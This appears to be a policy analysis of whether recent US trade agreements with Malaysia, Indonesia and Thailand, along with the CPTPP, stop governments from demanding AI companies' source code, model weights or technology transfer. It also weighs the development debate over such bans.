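The United States has gone further in its recent negotiations with South-East Asian governments, which wanted lower American tariffs. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025), signed on 26 October 2025, forbids Malaysia to require Americans to transfer technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. This ban is broader than the CPTPP's because it covers all software and protects companies that have not invested in Malaysia. The agreement places no matching duty on the United States.

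The agreement also lets American companies benefit from any commitments on services that Malaysia makes in trade agreements with countries outside South-East Asia. American companies would therefore gain from Malaysia's CPTPP commitments on services even though the United States is not a member.

Indonesia accepted a similar ban in an agreement signed in February 2026. It also promised not to create new barriers that treat American service companies worse than local ones (World Trade Institute, 2026). A new rule requiring 51 per cent Indonesian ownership of AI companies would break that promise if Indonesia applied it to Americans. Global Trade Alert's *Indonesian Government's commitments under "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade" with the United States* records a separate commitment to let American investors in without ownership restrictions. An annex also exempts American companies and goods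 from local-content rules.

According to the latest available reports, neither agreement is in force. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in July 2026 that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify its agreement. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the Indonesian agreement as "proposed".

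Thailand has not signed a full agreement with the United States. The White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States-Thailand Agreement* (October 2025) commits Thailand to easing limits on American ownership in telecoms and to avoiding measures that discriminate against American digital services. It doesn't mention source code or technology transfer. The telecoms commitment could matter to an American cloud company that wants its own Thai network and would otherwise face the 49 per cent cap on foreign-held votes.

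On 17 November 2026 the U.S. and Thai leaders signed a joint statement that the negotiations had largely concluded. Officials still had to review the legal details before signing the agreement itself, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026). Lohatepanont (2026) wrote in *Thailand and America Step Closer to a Trade Agreement* that it was unclear how many of the 2025 terms still applied. The final text could therefore contain a ban like Malaysia's.

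### Do these rules protect model weights?

Model weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because they are produced by training rather than written by programmers. The code that runs a model can be short and public while the weights remain secret. The CPTPP contains no definition that would extend the term "source code" to weights.

Some treaties also protect algorithms, but a ban limited to source code and the algorithms expressed in it probably doesn't cover weights. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in" source code. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A developer could argue that weights meet this definition, because they determine the exact calculations that turn a question into an answer. But the weights are in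 a separate file from the code. The code contains the general steps, such as multiplication, and the weights supply numbers for those steps.

The CPTPP could leave a gap when a developer sells access to its model from abroad. Suppose a Japanese developer serves customers in Vietnam from servers in Tokyo, and Vietnam demands a copy of the model's weights. The developer has no investment in Vietnam, so the ban on making investors transfer technology does not protect it. The source-code article probably doesn't either. The developer could still object if Vietnam also required it to run the model on local computers, because another article restricts such requirements.

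The wording in the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements is clearer. Private weights are a trade secret and the product of expensive research, so they very probably count as "a particular technology" or "proprietary knowledge". Once the agreements are in force, neither country could make an American developer hand over its weights in return for permission to operate.

Both agreements have an exception that lets regulators and courts demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection, but it doesn't mention weights. If weights are proprietary knowledge but not source code, the ban protects them and the exception does not clearly apply. A safety agency that wanted to test a model's weights for dangerous capabilities could argue that the ban doesn't cover a one-off order, because such an order is not a condition for doing business. That argument would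 be weaker if the agency demanded the weights of every new model before release.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticises the Indonesian agreement in *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* for preventing regulators and independent experts from reviewing algorithms and source code as a condition of market access. The group is right that Indonesia could not generally require every American company to submit its code before launch. But Indonesian regulators could still inspect a particular product, and a licensing rule could probably require test results or access to the finished model, without the source code.

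### Mandates and conditions on benefits

A government can make a condition compulsory or attach it to an optional benefit. Under Article 9.10 of the CPTPP, a country could not require foreign data centres to share their designs as a condition of entry, but it could let them in freely and offer an eight-year tax exemption to those that train 600 people. The article expressly lets governments tie benefits to training or employing workers, building facilities, and carrying out research. RCEP contains a similar permission.

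The CPTPP bars members from making benefits conditional on local purchases or certain trade restrictions, but not on technology transfer. A member could therefore offer a tax break to a developer that shared its technology, though it could not compel the developer to share it. The American agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia ban only conditions "for doing business", so they probably allow such an offer too.

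The table compares the main conditions.

| Condition | WTO rules | CPTPP | US–Malaysia agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% local ownership | Allowed, unless the country has promised to open the service without a cap | Allowed only if the country listed an exception | Depends partly on Malaysia's promises to other countries |
| Technology transfer in return for entry | Mostly allowed | Banned for investors | Banned |
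| Training in return for entry | Mostly allowed | Allowed, if it does not transfer a particular technology | Probably the same |
| Training or research in return for a tax break | Generally allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Local equipment in return for a tax break | Banned | Banned | Not clearly covered, but the WTO ban applies |
| Technology transfer in a public contract | Allowed, unless the country has joined the WTO's procurement agreement | Restricted for larger contracts | Exempt from the ban |

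A condition attached to a benefit is effectively mandatory if a company can't operate without that benefit. Thailand's 2026 training duty applies only to the tax exemption, so a company that refuses to train anyone loses the exemption but can still operate. If the Board of Investment also made the duty a condition of exempting data centres from the majority-ownership rule, many foreign companies would have to comply to enter at all. A treaty partner could then argue that Thailand had made training a condition of entry.

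Governments can also seek technology transfer through public contracts, because many treaties exempt government purchases from their ban on transfer requirements. Malaysia's health ministry could ask an American developer to train Malaysian engineers or install the model's weights on ministry computers as part of a contract. However, the WTO's procurement agreement forbids members to demand technology licences or local content in the contracts it covers, and the CPTPP has a similar rule. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia have not joined the WTO's procurement agreement, and Thailand and Indonesia are not in the CPTPP either, so they have more freedom to bargain as buyers.

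### The dispute over who benefits

Supporters of the bans argue that companies invest less in research if foreign governments can force them to share the results. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott's model of China's policy supports this. A treaty can also reassure a company that fears the host government will change the terms after the company has built a data centre. Jiang and colleagues found larger gains in China after it joined the WTO, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

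Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) makes a similar case in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). It says companies can still share technology through voluntary commercial contracts, and that Malaysia has accepted such provisions in other trade agreements. The CPTPP is one example, although its source-code ban is narrower.

Critics reply that rich countries are denying other countries policies they once used. The economist Ha-Joon Chang made this argument about industrial policy in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). Switzerland had no lasting national patent law until 1888, so its manufacturers could copy foreign inventions freely, and the United States did not protect foreign authors' copyright until 1891. China used joint-venture rules much more recently. The European Union is now proposing joint ventures and technology licences as conditions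 for some foreign manufacturers.

These examples show that countries have grown rich while borrowing technology on easy terms, but not that compulsory transfer was the reason. Swiss firms had skilled chemists who could use what they copied, and Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner also improved greatly. The critics are more persuasive about the imbalance in bargaining power. The WTO's patent agreement obliges rich members to encourage technology transfer to the least-developed countries, but it doesn't specify how much. This obligation is far weaker than the detailed bans poorer countries are now accepting.

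A host government that loses the right to demand an AI model's weights gives up less than the critics suggest. Free models may catch up with that model within months, and a developer that can sell from abroad would probably refuse to hand over the weights. The bans could do more harm if they prevented a government from requiring experienced engineers to teach local ones, because that know-how stays useful longer than the weights. The exceptions for tax breaks and public contracts reduce this harm, but mainly for governments that can afford the tax breaks or buy a lot of AI.

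Malaysia's ministry defended the American agreement mainly as a way to secure a tariff of 19 per cent rather than 24 per cent or more. Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth RM198.65 billion in 2024, so a five-point difference would have been at most about RM10 billion a year (roughly $2.4 billion), since some goods were exempt. To save that much, a government might reasonably give up a power that it had little hope of using against an AI company.

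The US Supreme Court later found that the law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, as Lohatepanont explains. The administration has since imposed other tariffs under different laws, and Malaysia was still negotiating in late November 2026 to keep its total rate within 19 per cent, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). Malaysia's agreement expressly allows the United States to impose further tariffs for security or to counter unfair trade, so even ratification would not guarantee the 19 per cent limit. Malaysia could withdraw with 180 days' notice, and Indonesia could leave its agreement with 30 days' notice.
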